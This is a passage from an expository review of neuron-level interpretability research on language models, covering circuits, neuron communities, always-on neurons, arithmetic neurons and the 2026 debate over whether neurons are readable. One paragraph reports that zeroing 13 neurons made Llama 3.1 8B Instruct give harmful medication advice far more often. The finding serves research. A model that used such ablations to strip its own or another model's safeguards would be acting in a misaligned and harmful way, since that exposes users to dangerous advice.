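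Copying the top-ranked neurons' activations in layer 19 from the San Francisco prompt to the Dallas prompt raised the probability of "Sacramento" from 0.07% to 15.4%. Neuron 270 accounted for an estimated 70 to 80% of the predicted effect. When the experiment covered several layers, the model came to prefer "Sacramento" to "Austin" in 9 of 12 runs, some of which changed as few as five neurons in the last eight layers.

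The large effects of the top few neurons aren't surprising by themselves, since any ranking of more than 200,000 neurons will have some at the top with large effects. But these neurons weren't especially selective. They were active above the chosen threshold on 12.1% of tokens, compared with 9.5% for neurons in general. Their strongest activation in a prompt, however, was on average 7.95 standard deviations from their mean, compared with 4.13 for all neurons. So a neuron can be active fairly often and still have most of its influence at a few tokens. If this holds more widely, a high firing rate isn't a good reason to exclude a neuron from a circuit.

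### What small circuits leave open

A neuron in a small circuit can have more than one meaning. When Arora and colleagues traced addition problems, they found that the negative pole of neuron 10677 in layer 21 contributed to the answer almost only when the sum ended in 1. It received an average of 2.4% of the credit on those problems and 0.04% on the others. Yet it is described as responding to the word "and" before lists, and someone reading its top passages would probably take it for a neuron that handles generic text.

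Arora and colleagues looked at 500 nodes for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". Neuron 4140 in layer 17 fires on plural nouns in several languages, as one would hope. Neuron 8600 in layer 25 is also in the agreement circuit, but the description of one of its poles is about the word "Times". This description could be wrong, or the neuron could have functions besides agreement.

Descriptions of this kind may also focus on the wrong part of the text. *ADAG* (Arora et al.) estimated how much each earlier token contributed to a neuron's strongest activations. The preceding eight tokens explained most of the activation only in the first three layers. In later layers, the cause was often further back, so the words around the highlighted token could look unrelated even if the neuron was responding to something specific.

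The representation in a small circuit can still be distributed. At the subject of the sentence, the five highest-scoring neurons had scores of 0.151, 0.112, 0.090, 0.058 and 0.057. Because the scores fall off gradually, the information about grammatical number seems to be spread over a few dozen neurons, far fewer than the 14,336 in a layer, with no single neuron carrying most of it.

Small circuits can also be hard to interpret. When Arora and colleagues removed connections between the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness.

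The benchmark is narrow. Its sentences follow four templates, and m compares only two forms of the same verb, so a circuit can score perfectly without containing any of the neurons that make the model expect a verb. Circuits can also differ between templates. In Pythia 70M, Marks and colleagues found that the circuits for agreement across a relative clause and across a prepositional phrase overlapped a lot, but the circuits for the other two types overlapped less with these.

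Some evidence now comes from outside the templates. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) used RelP without pairs to study Pythia 1B and narrowed the circuit to 18 neurons and one attention head, which carry what they call the primary channel for agreement. The attention head moves information about the subject to the position where the model predicts the verb. They found this circuit using sentences with a prepositional phrase, but it also worked on their other sentence types and on examples from Wikipedia articles.

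Besides scoring the neurons against zero, Yao and colleagues mean-ablated them to see whether the preference for the right verb disappeared, and copied in their activations from the partner sentence to see whether the preference reversed. A neuron with the same activation on both sentences can't contribute to a reversal, so the copying test should expose a circuit made of constant neurons.

Yao and colleagues also found that the number of neurons involved can change while the behaviour stays much the same. After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, Pythia 1B chose correctly on both sentences in 99.0% of pairs. They estimated how many neurons at the subject they needed for at least half of the full effect on both tests. The number was 42 at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. Of the 21 neurons at step 18,000, 20 were also in the set at step 50,000. The size of a circuit therefore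 depends on the stage of training as well as the task.

There is less evidence from tasks other than grammar and simple facts. In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues studied over 150 variants of a prompt that sometimes gets Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give dangerous advice about medication. The unmodified model gave harmful advice in 28% of its answers to the original prompt. Zeroing 13 neurons that respond to the word "pills" raised this to 88%, but also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%. So a small group of neurons can strongly affect free-form answers too, though all the prompts were variations on a single message.

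## Groups of neurons and always-on neurons in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues chose a task, such as subject–verb agreement, and then looked for the neurons responsible for it. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, started with the neurons instead. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts, looked for groups of neurons that were repeatedly important on the same prompts, and then examined what each group did. They found thousands of groups, as well as 17 neurons that ranked among the most important so often that the researchers had to treat them separately.

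### From ten million prompts to groups of neurons

Half of the prompts came from educational web pages, a quarter from Wikipedia and a quarter from web pages about mathematics. About 500,000 more came from smaller sources such as code and quizzes. For every neuron, Shilov and colleagues computed an attribution score at the last token of the prompt:

score = |h × ∂(log p)/∂h|

Here h is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of the model's most likely next token. The score roughly estimates how much log p would change if the activation fell to zero. It ignores the sign of that change, so a neuron that works against the prediction can rank as high as one that supports it. For each prompt, the researchers listed the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, or 150 neurons out of 430,080. They left out the last two layers, where importance was less concentrated in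 a few neurons.

The next step is to find neurons that tend to be on the list together. Simply counting shared prompts doesn't work, because two neurons that are both on the list very often will share many prompts even if they have nothing to do with each other. Shilov and colleagues therefore used a z-score, which measures how far the count is above what the two neurons' individual frequencies would produce by chance. An invented example, which treats unrelated neurons as independent, shows the difference:

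| | Two frequent neurons | Two ordinary neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that list each neuron | 2,000,000 | 3,500 |
| Shared prompts expected by chance | 400,000 | 1.2 |
| Standard deviation of that number | 620 | 1.1 |
| Actual shared prompts | 401,000 | 50 |
| z-score | 1.6 | 44 |

By raw count, the frequent pair's link is 8,000 times as strong as the ordinary pair's. But its count is only 1.6 standard deviations above chance, compared with 44 for the ordinary pair. Shilov and colleagues kept a link only if the two neurons shared at least five prompts and the link's z-score was at least 8.

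The correction is less effective for very frequent neurons. With ten million prompts, two neurons that are each on the list 20% of the time reach a z-score of 8 if they appear together 1.2% more often than expected by chance. Almost any weak shared influence could cause that, so frequent neurons may still have links to many unrelated groups.

The Leiden algorithm then divided the neurons into groups. It searches for the division with the highest total z-score inside the groups, minus a penalty γ for every pair of neurons in the same group. At γ = 32, putting the two ordinary neurons together raises this score by 12 (44 − 32), but at γ = 64 it lowers the score by 20. Higher values of γ therefore give smaller groups. Shilov and colleagues used six values from 32 to 1,024, pooled the results and kept groups of up to 128 neurons, which they call communities.

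### Testing whether a community matters

Neurons can appear on the same prompts without doing anything together, so Shilov and colleagues tested the communities on about nine million new prompts. For each test, they chose some of the layers containing a community's neurons, set neurons in those layers to zero at the last token, and measured the KL divergence from the original prediction.

| Test | Neurons set to zero in the chosen layers | KL divergence needed to pass |
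|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the community and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |

In the paper's terms, a community explains a prompt if it passes all three tests in the same layers. The layer necessity test is needed because any group would seem sufficient in layers that the prediction doesn't depend on.

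The thresholds allow the model's output to change a fair amount. If the top token has a probability of 0.9 and we group all others together, a KL divergence of 0.2 means a drop to about 0.62, and 0.7 means a drop to about 0.33. "Sufficient" also has a narrow meaning here, because the test leaves all the other layers, the attention layers and the processing of earlier tokens intact. It shows only that the model can do without the other neurons in a few layers, at one token.

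### The 17 always-on neurons

An always-on neuron is one that ranks in its layer's top five on more than 20% of prompts. The average neuron does so on 0.035% of prompts (5/14,336), so the cutoff is over 570 times the average.

This is different from a high firing rate. A neuron that fires weakly on 90% of tokens might never make the top five, while one that fires on a quarter of tokens could qualify if it has a large effect each time. The score also effectively uses a baseline of zero, so constant activity counts toward a neuron's score, as it did in the agreement circuits. An always-on neuron could therefore be tracking something present in most text or acting as a large fixed offset.

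Shilov and colleagues don't test which it is. After the Leiden algorithm formed the groups, they removed the 17 neurons from them but left those neurons active in every test of sufficiency and layer necessity. They report no experiment in the paper or its appendices that turns these neurons off, and they don't describe what the neurons respond to.

Every claim that a community is sufficient is therefore conditional on any always-on neurons in the same layers. The paper doesn't test whether a community preserves the prediction when those neurons are zeroed too. If the prediction changed, mean ablation could show whether the community depends on their variation or only their average. The 17 always-on neurons can be in at most 17 of the 30 layers. In the remaining layers, of which there are at least 13, a community that passes the sufficiency test does so without them, but the paper doesn't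 report those layers separately.

Shilov and colleagues also name four of the 17 neurons, and three of those four are among the 12 that Arora and colleagues removed from their circuits by hand. This overlap shows that the neurons don't turn up only with one set of prompts. But it is weak evidence about what the neurons do, because both teams scored neurons against a baseline of zero.

Zeroing always-on neurons is risky. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that masking just five neurons in Llama 3 8B Instruct, a close relative of Llama 3.1 8B, raised perplexity from about 11 to over a million. The search found the same critical neurons regardless of the input text. If some always-on neurons are this critical, zeroing them would ruin the model's prediction and make every community look insufficient.

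In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether neurons of this kind are just large constants. They looked for units that were among the most active in their part of the model on each of four prompts, covering general knowledge, maths, code and multilingual tasks. They call the smallest set whose removal makes the model collapse "keystone neurons". Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has 90 of them. Zeroing these neurons reduced accuracy on four benchmarks to zero and raised perplexity on web text from 12 to 522. Zeroing 90 random units left perplexity at 12.

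Ji and colleagues then fixed each keystone neuron at its average over a response instead of at zero. Accuracy was still zero on all four benchmarks. This replacement keeps any constant offset the neurons provide, so their variation seems to matter, even though it is small relative to their average.

This result has some weaknesses. The averages came from the few prompts used to find the neurons, and may not suit the benchmarks. Guessing would score 25% on one benchmark's four-option questions, so an accuracy of zero suggests that the model stopped giving usable answers. That makes it hard to tell what information was lost. Ji and colleagues also count rows of the attention matrices as neurons, and it's unclear whether their 90 neurons include any of the 17 always-on ones.

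### Six neurons for the word after "an"

The most detailed example is a community that makes the model choose a word starting with a vowel sound after "an". It has six neurons in the part that Shilov and colleagues studied, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. Four of those layers also contain an always-on neuron. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential", at 75% probability. Without the six neurons, the top prediction is "crucial", at 33%.

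The full community passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in the article "an". This shows that the community is specific to "an", but not how often the model depends on it. To measure that, Shilov and colleagues intervened in the six layers on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the community had passed the tests on them.

| What stays active in the six layers | Median KL divergence |
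|---|---|
| Everything except six random neurons | Near 0 |
| Everything except the six community neurons | 4.99 |
| Only the four always-on neurons | 3.15 |
| The six community neurons and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 |
| Only the six community neurons | Not tested |

Ten neurons out of 86,016 are enough to keep the prediction nearly intact on most of these prompts. The always-on neurons can't preserve the prediction alone, and we don't know whether the other six can because the last row is untested.

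Removing only the six neurons does more damage than removing them together with almost everything else in those layers. This may be because some of the other neurons make words that don't fit after "an" more likely, and the six normally outweigh them.

Removing the six neurons had little effect on a few prompts. These prompts tended to be common expressions, such as "to give you an", where the next word is almost certainly "example". The model probably has other ways of completing them.

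### Why removing one neuron does almost nothing

Shilov and colleagues then took 100 prompts on which the community had passed and tested all 64 on/off combinations of its six neurons. They kept the always-on neurons active and set all other neurons in the six layers to zero. Each of the six neurons is in a different layer, so the table lists them by layer.

| Community neurons kept | Mean KL divergence |
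|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| Layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Layers 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| Layers 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 produces most of the effect when it is the only one left, but removing it from the full set makes almost no difference. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. The neurons contribute unequally, but they can partly replace one another.

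This kind of redundancy doesn't require any neuron to respond to the loss of another. It can arise just from how models turn logits into probabilities. Suppose that without the community, the log-odds of a suitable word are −4, and each of six equal neurons adds 2:

| Neurons removed | Log-odds | Probability of a suitable word | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.9997 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.998 | 0.0015 |
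| 3 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 6 | −4 | 0.02 | 4.0 |

Every neuron contributes equally, but the first one removed seems useless because the model was already almost certain. The real neurons could also actively compensate for a removed neuron, since neurons in later layers can respond to its missing output. The experiment doesn't distinguish these possibilities.

Either way, an experiment that ablated one neuron at a time would have found that none of the six mattered.

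By contrast, a community of seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text, such as the file name "Delta.exe". Removing just one of them, neuron 6134 in layer 23, raised the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

The "an" community looks quite different from a 2023 result, in which researchers reported that a single MLP neuron in GPT-2 Large, neuron 892 in layer 31, was crucial for predicting "an". The model's top prediction was "an" for a prompt about picking a fruit from an apple tree, and "a" when the prompt used a lemon tree instead. Copying the neuron's activation from the apple prompt to the lemon prompt restored 50% of the difference between the two words' logits, while copying the whole layer restored 49%.

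The two results are compatible. The GPT-2 neuron helps the model produce "an", whereas the Llama community determines what comes after it. The tests were also different. Copying in an activation shows what a neuron can do, but not whether the model needs it. A similar test would also have suggested that the layer 14 neuron in Llama was the single neuron responsible for its task, since keeping only that neuron lowers the KL divergence from 4.56 to 0.68. The GPT-2 researchers also found other neurons whose output vectors pointed towards "an", though less strongly.

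### How much the communities explain

For 10.3% of the new prompts, some community explains the contribution of at least one layer. The share falls to 8.7% for at least four layers and 3.3% for at least twelve. Communities of no more than 16 neurons still explain at least one layer's contribution for 6.7% of prompts.

Some of this would happen by chance. As a baseline, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities within each layer, so that every community kept its size and its layers but lost any real connection between its members. In a smaller run, the shuffled communities explained 2.91% of prompts, compared with 9.94% for the real ones. Random groups can explain some prompts partly because they contain influential neurons and have many chances to pass. For example, a community that spans six layers can be tested on 21 runs of consecutive layers from its list. The paper gives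 this baseline only for the loosest standard, so it's unclear how many random groups would explain four layers or more.

The same run compared ways of scoring neurons. Communities based on activation alone explained 2.5 to 2.7% of prompts, worse than the shuffled baseline. Communities based on the gradient alone explained 6.31%. How strongly a neuron activates is therefore a poor guide to which neurons work together.

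To get an overview of what the communities do, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, sort 5,281 of them into eight classes. For each community, they gave it up to 100 prompts, with Llama's predictions before and after removing the community.

| What the communities do | Share of communities | Share of explained prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Complete a familiar phrase | 42% | 31% |
| Hold down a particular token | 20% | 20% |
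| Handle the format of text or code | 9% | 19% |
| Promote the vocabulary of a topic | 9% | 3% |
| Finish a partly written word | 8% | 6% |
| Look up or compute an answer | 4% | 3% |
| Apply a rule of grammar | 3% | 15% |
| Anything else | 5% | 3% |

Only 9% of the communities deal with a topic, such as football or abstract algebra. The rest mostly have functions that could be useful in text on any subject. For example, one pair of neurons in layer 29 suppresses the word "fraction". Removing them raises the probability of "fractions" after "we could conceivably give" from 21% to 74%. Neurons like these would look generic to someone searching for a shared topic. The labels are only approximate, and common behaviours were easier for the method to find.

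The other 90% of prompts don't show that most computation is spread over large numbers of neurons, because the method could have missed communities. There may have been too few relevant prompts, the scores may have overlooked some neurons, or Leiden may have split a group in two. Leiden also puts each neuron in only one group at each value of γ, although a neuron may take part in several mechanisms. The method looks only at the last token, so it misses groups whose neurons work at different positions in the text.

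### Adding numbers, months, weekdays and hours

In the same model, a group of 28 neurons in layer 18 performs the same function for topics that seem unrelated. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how the model answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and later turns 14 into February, rather than counting around a circle of 12 months.

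Feucht and colleagues found evidence for the intermediate sum by copying part of the residual stream from one prompt to another. When they copied it from the August question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. In cases where the model had got the month wrong, copying still revealed the correct sum 63% of the time. For example, the model fails on "twenty months after October", but the residual stream contains the correct sum, 30.

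To find the neurons responsible, the researchers first located the few directions in the stream that hold the answer at layer 18. They then measured what fraction of each neuron's output vector lies in those directions:

ω = (length of the part within those directions) / (length of the whole vector)

A random vector would have an ω of about 0.06 for addition, where there are 16 such directions out of 4,096. Feucht and colleagues set the cutoff at 0.4, which 28 neurons passed for addition, 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. The 28 addition neurons included all of those for months and weekdays, and all but one of those for hours.

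They checked the 28 neurons by zeroing them and, in a separate test, by zeroing everything else in the layer. The table gives accuracy on questions that go forward by at most one full cycle and on sums of two numbers up to 100.

| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 | The 28 zeroed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
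| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

Feucht and colleagues, unlike Shilov and colleagues, didn't keep any extra neurons active in the layer, so this is a stricter test of sufficiency. Without the 28 neurons, the model still does much better than guessing, so other parts of it must contribute. When only the 28 were kept, most of the new errors were on large sums, which suggests that the cutoff missed some neurons.

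The activation of each of the 28 neurons rises and falls as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Neurons with the same period jointly write an angle to the residual stream, like the position of a hand on a dial. On the dial with period 100, 22 and 23 are only 3.6 degrees apart and hard to tell apart, but they are at opposite ends of the dial with period 2. The numbers 12 and 22 share a position on the dials with periods 2, 5 and 10, but are opposite each other on the dial with period 20. Together, the positions on all the dials identify the sum. When the researchers zeroed just the two neurons with period 2, the model gave more probability to answers that were off by one.

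These neurons are a real example of broad tuning, like the hypothetical neurons for the time of year. A neuron with period 10 responds similarly to sums of 3, 13 and 23, so its activation alone isn't enough to tell which sum is present. The sum is distributed over the group, which makes up only 0.2% of the layer. Someone reading passages that activate such a neuron might see birthdays, deadlines, flight times and sums, and conclude that it holds several unrelated concepts. Feucht and colleagues studied these neurons only on questions that involve addition, so the neurons may have other roles in other text.

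Shilov and colleagues also used these neurons to check their scores. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in layer 18 included 17 of the 28 for addition and 14 of the 15 for weekdays. Forty random neurons would include fewer than one of them on average.

### "Common neurons" in searches for knowledge

Researchers looking for knowledge about a particular subject often remove neurons that turn up for every subject, much as Arora and colleagues did with circuits. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025) made this an explicit step in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*. They gave Llama 2 7B multiple-choice questions in six school subjects and six languages, and used attribution scores to list the important neurons for each question. They call a neuron common if it appears on more than 30% of the lists.

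They also give less weight to neurons that recur without passing that threshold. They multiply each score by log(N/(n + 1)), where N is the number of lists and n is the number that include the neuron. With 552 questions, the multiplier is 4.5 for a neuron on 5 lists and 1.3 for one on 150.

The common neurons are mostly in the last layers, and many have an obvious effect on the output. One promotes "in", "and" and "to", another promotes punctuation, and others promote the letters "B" or "C". The model had to answer every question with the letter of an option, so a neuron for "B" could be useful whether the question was about biology or geography. The activity of these neurons can still be informative, even though it has little to do with the subject.

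To test the filter, Chen and colleagues doubled or zeroed the activations of the neurons selected for a question. They divided the average change in the right answer's probability on related questions by the change on unrelated ones, so a higher ratio means more specific neurons.

| Neurons changed | Subjects, doubled | Subjects, zeroed | Languages, doubled | Languages, zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
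| Common neurons included | 2.8 | 1.8 | 10.4 | 8.5 |
| Common neurons removed | 4.4 | 5.6 | 41.2 | 36.0 |

The filter helps to find specific neurons, but the ratio can't show that the common ones are unimportant. Suppose a set of neurons changes the right answer's probability by 18% on related questions and 10% on unrelated ones, a ratio of 1.8. If common neurons account for 8 points of each change, removing them leaves 10% and 2%, and the ratio rises to 5. Yet the common neurons caused almost half of the original effect on the related questions.

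Even after filtering, any two school subjects shared 35 to 49% of their neurons, compared with 2 to 13% for two languages. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that single neurons store concepts from several subjects. The addition neurons suggest that the overlap could also arise because physics and chemistry questions require some of the same operations.

Filtering can also change where a model's knowledge appears to be. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) removes neurons that are important on all seven of its tasks before mapping the rest. In Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, the remaining important neurons were spread across all the MLP layers, unlike neurons selected by score alone.

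## The 2026 dispute over whether neurons are readable as they stand

The addition neurons in Llama 3.1 8B fire on questions about months, hours and ordinary sums, and do the same calculation for each. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in an essay that most neurons likewise have one function, and seem to have several unrelated ones only because researchers have misread them. He describes the essay as a working hypothesis. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire, and in 2023 he started the OpenAI project that used GPT-4 to explain GPT-2 XL's neurons. His colleagues published a technical companion to the essay in November, and other researchers soon raised objections to both pieces.

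### One main job per pole

Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a dense model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have a single main job, though many of these also have minor offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he can't yet explain the remaining 2 to 4%. He reports similar results for mixture-of-experts models and for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

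The estimate counts poles, and it would be lower for whole neurons. A gated neuron with one job at its positive pole and another at its negative pole counts as two successes, although it has two jobs. Even if each neuron were allowed one job per pole, only 81% of neurons (0.9²) would qualify if the poles were independent. But having a different job at each pole doesn't make a neuron much harder to read, because the sign of the activation shows which job is in use.

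The number also depends on which activations a researcher dismisses as weak. One neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata finds that weak activations mostly add related topics like these. When he looked more closely at strong activations in some small samples, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He warns against treating any such score as precise, and says he kept one in the essay because early reviewers wanted at least a rough number.

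The Titanic neuron also shows how a tool can make a neuron look polysemantic. Some of the passages it responded to seemed unrelated to ships, but the neuron was often detecting that the next word was "boat". The tool used only the text before the token, so it couldn't show what those passages had in common.

The 90% does not show an improvement on the 1.7% of neurons that the OpenAI project explained well, because the two studies used different models, tools and standards, as the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech深科技 points out in *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (2026). The 1.7% is the share of neurons whose activations a short description could predict, while the 90% depends on someone's judgement of what counts as a single job.

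### How one job could grow into several

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalisation. A neuron starts with one trigger, gains others that are close to it, and then gains others that are close to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", which contains them, and then "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy".

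If superposition is right, and a network puts concepts on the same neuron simply because they rarely interfere, then knowing one trigger is almost no help in predicting the others. Under recursive generalisation, a researcher who knows some of the triggers can guess where to look for more. Shone and Dunlap's finding that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts at once fits either account, because a neuron could still add them at different times.

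A long enough chain of associations can connect almost anything. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), describes an example that begins with yellow rapeseed flowers, spreads to other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and ends with broccoli. Each step is reasonable, but a clever observer could probably find a similar path between triggers picked at random. Annotators studying BERT found patterns along random directions about as often as along real units. A fair test would mix triggers from different neurons and check how often people or AI agents still found a convincing chain.

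Watching a neuron during training gives better evidence, because the theory also predicts the order in which the neuron's responses develop. The response to "diy" should appear after the response to "iy" and before the response to "do it yourself". Cammarata says he has found this kind of growth everywhere he has looked.

Recursive generalisation explains odd mixtures better than it explains broad activity. If a neuron's first trigger occurs on 0.5% of tokens, and it gains ten offshoots that are equally common and never overlap, it fires on only 5.5% of tokens. It would need 159 offshoots to reach 80%, and "one main job" would then be a poor description of it. A neuron that fires on most text is more likely to have a job that most text requires, or to be active mostly at levels that don't matter.

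### The early evidence from image models

The belief that networks mix unrelated concepts came partly from InceptionV1, an image-recognition model from 2014. Its neuron 4e:55 responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a sharp V shape that opens outwards. It also responds to foxes' faces, flames and V-shaped jets of water, while round shapes suppress it. The new description explains more of the evidence than "cats and cars", which doesn't account for the response to jets of water.

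The 2020 essay *Zoom In*, which Cammarata co-wrote, gave a second example. A car neuron in InceptionV1 appeared to pass its signal to several dog neurons in the next layer, which suggested that the network stored "car" in a combination of them. He now reports that nothing later in the network uses that combination. According to 雷峰网, the supposed dog neurons respond to symmetrical objects that face the camera. The training images included far more dogs than cars, so the method that generated pictures to represent each neuron tended to produce dogs.

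Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer made sense. Cammarata trained a network of the same size on the same data, but with a more modern design, and found that 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixing, the new network should have had the same problem. Better tools can't be the whole explanation either, because the old design still produces messy late layers when he retrains it.

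However, the modern design includes residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and so let information bypass the layer. Concepts might now overlap in this running sum instead of in the neurons, much as Linsefors expects in transformers. The network as a whole might therefore still use superposition.

To test the effect of a real shortage of neurons, Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The layer had no residual connection, so all information had to pass through those ten neurons. After training, they responded to broader categories of features rather than to unrelated ones. 雷峰网 reports that a single neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

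A neuron can also become broadly active by replacing several narrower ones. If ten curve detectors each fire on 3% of image patches and never fire on the same patch, a single neuron that replaces them all fires on 30%. Its activation is less specific than that of any of the ten, but it still indicates a curve.

The experiment is weaker evidence against superposition because, in the toy models, networks stored extra concepts in overlapping directions only when the concepts were rare. Curves occur in nearly every picture, although a curve at a particular angle and position is less common. Compressing a late layer, where the concepts are more specialised, would be a harder test.

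### Zeroing the weakest 92% of activations

Tigges and colleagues tested whether a language model's predictions depend on its weak activations. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, whereas the 90% estimate came from a different model. In each layer, the experts that the router picks for a token have 4,096 neurons in total. The researchers kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 3,776 to zero. The model's next-token loss rose by 2.9%.

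If the original loss were 2.0, this would be a rise of 0.058, and perplexity would go up by about 6%. That is a small average increase for removing 92.2% of the activations, but it doesn't show whether the weak activations matter a little on many tokens or a lot on a few. If the damage all fell on one token in 100, the loss on those tokens would rise by 5.8, and the correct token's probability would fall by a factor of about 330.

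The result is evidence against one way that concepts could be spread across neurons. Suppose the 320 strong neurons have activations of 1, the 3,776 weak ones have activations of 0.05, and every output vector has length 1.

| Directions of the output vectors | Length of the strong neurons' sum | Length of the weak neurons' sum |
|---|---|---|
| Random in both groups | 17.9 | 3.1 |
| Random for the strong, identical for the weak | 17.9 | 189 |

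If the weak neurons' output vectors point in random directions, they mostly cancel, and zeroing them removes about 3% of the squared length of the layer's output. If they all point the same way, because each holds a small share of the same concept, together they outweigh the strong neurons by a factor of ten, and zeroing them would ruin the model's prediction. Since the loss barely rose, thousands of weak activations probably don't add up like this very often on ordinary text, though smaller groups still could.

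Much of what looks like a response to generic text may be weak activity that the model can do without. In Llama 3.1 8B, a gated neuron's activation is positive on about half of all tokens in every language tested, so counting positive values makes almost any neuron look broadly active. In the Qwen experiment, the average neuron was kept on only 7.8% of the tokens that reached its expert.

Some neurons could still be strongly active on almost every token. If 100 of the 4,096 were always in the top 320, the other 3,996 would share the remaining 220 places, and each would be kept on 5.5% of tokens on average. The total kept per token would still be 320. The experiment therefore limits how many neurons can be strongly active on most tokens, but it doesn't show that there are none.

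### How much the strongest activations matter

Tigges and colleagues found that influence is concentrated in the top and bottom 3% of activations. Some of this concentration is inevitable, because a neuron contributes in proportion to its activation. If activations followed a normal distribution, the most extreme 6% would make up about a third of the total squared activation. For them to account for most of the influence, the distribution must have more extreme values, or the model must use strong activations disproportionately.

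The top 3% of tokens for a neuron can also be spread across many passages. If they were scattered independently, 95% of 100-token passages would contain at least one. They will cluster in a few passages for a neuron about Colorado, but could appear in nearly every passage for a neuron that tracks the ends of clauses. The clause neuron would still look generic to someone comparing the topics of those passages.

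To describe what strong activations do, the researchers traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output. They grouped the neuron's activations by these connections and called each group a mode. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

Modes describe broadly active neurons better than topics do. A neuron that lowers the model's confidence whenever a passage repeats might fire on both recipes and court rulings but do the same thing in each. Counting modes could reveal this shared function, which reading the neuron's top passages would not. The count also has a threshold problem, because it depends on how similar two sets of connections must be to belong to one mode. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

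### Predicting a neuron from its description

The strongest support for reading neurons directly comes from tests of whether a neuron's description predicts when it fires on new passages. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents investigate each neuron and write a description. Given only that description, a judge model could distinguish passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy.

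Random text makes this fairly easy. Suppose a neuron fires only on text about Colorado, half the passages in a test are about Colorado, and 5% of random passages mention some other American place.

| Description given to the judge | Accuracy when the rest is random text | Accuracy when the rest is about other US states |
|---|---|---|
| "Colorado" | 100% | 100% |
| "Places in the United States" | 97.5% | 50% |

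The vague description does almost as well as the exact one against random text, but no better than guessing against similar text. The 95% result therefore shows that the descriptions are roughly right, but not how precise they are. The test would also underrate an accurate description of a neuron that fires strongly on most text, because random passages would activate it too.

Cammarata's essay includes a harder test, which DeepTech深科技 describes. One agent wrote a detailed description of a neuron. A second agent, with no access to the neuron's weights or activations, used that description to write text that should make the neuron fire and similar text that should not. The team tested 200 randomly chosen neurons this way. Among the descriptions they could properly evaluate, 76% of the texts meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the counterexamples.

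This would be an accuracy of 82.5% if it were scored like the judge's test, with equal numbers of both kinds of text. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the result is good for a test that used deliberately similar text. GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons had done worse on a comparable check, even though the researchers picked descriptions with very high scores. Those neurons fired on 64% of the words that fit their descriptions.

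This test can't detect when a description omits something the neuron responds to. For example, a neuron might fire on both recipes and tax forms but be described only as "recipes". The second agent writes recipes, which all activate the neuron, and restaurant reviews, which don't. The description gets a perfect score even though it leaves out tax forms. DeepTech深科技 also notes that a description can predict many new examples and still be incomplete.

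Tigges and colleagues also had agents write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is hard without understanding what activates a neuron most strongly. But an agent needs to find only one good trigger, so the recipe and tax neuron could pass this test too.

### Restoring the damage from an ablation

Another test measures whether a description preserves a neuron's effect on the model. The researchers ablated a neuron, replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. They compared the repair with a ceiling, the most that they could have restored:

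recovery = damage repaired by the simulation / damage that could be repaired

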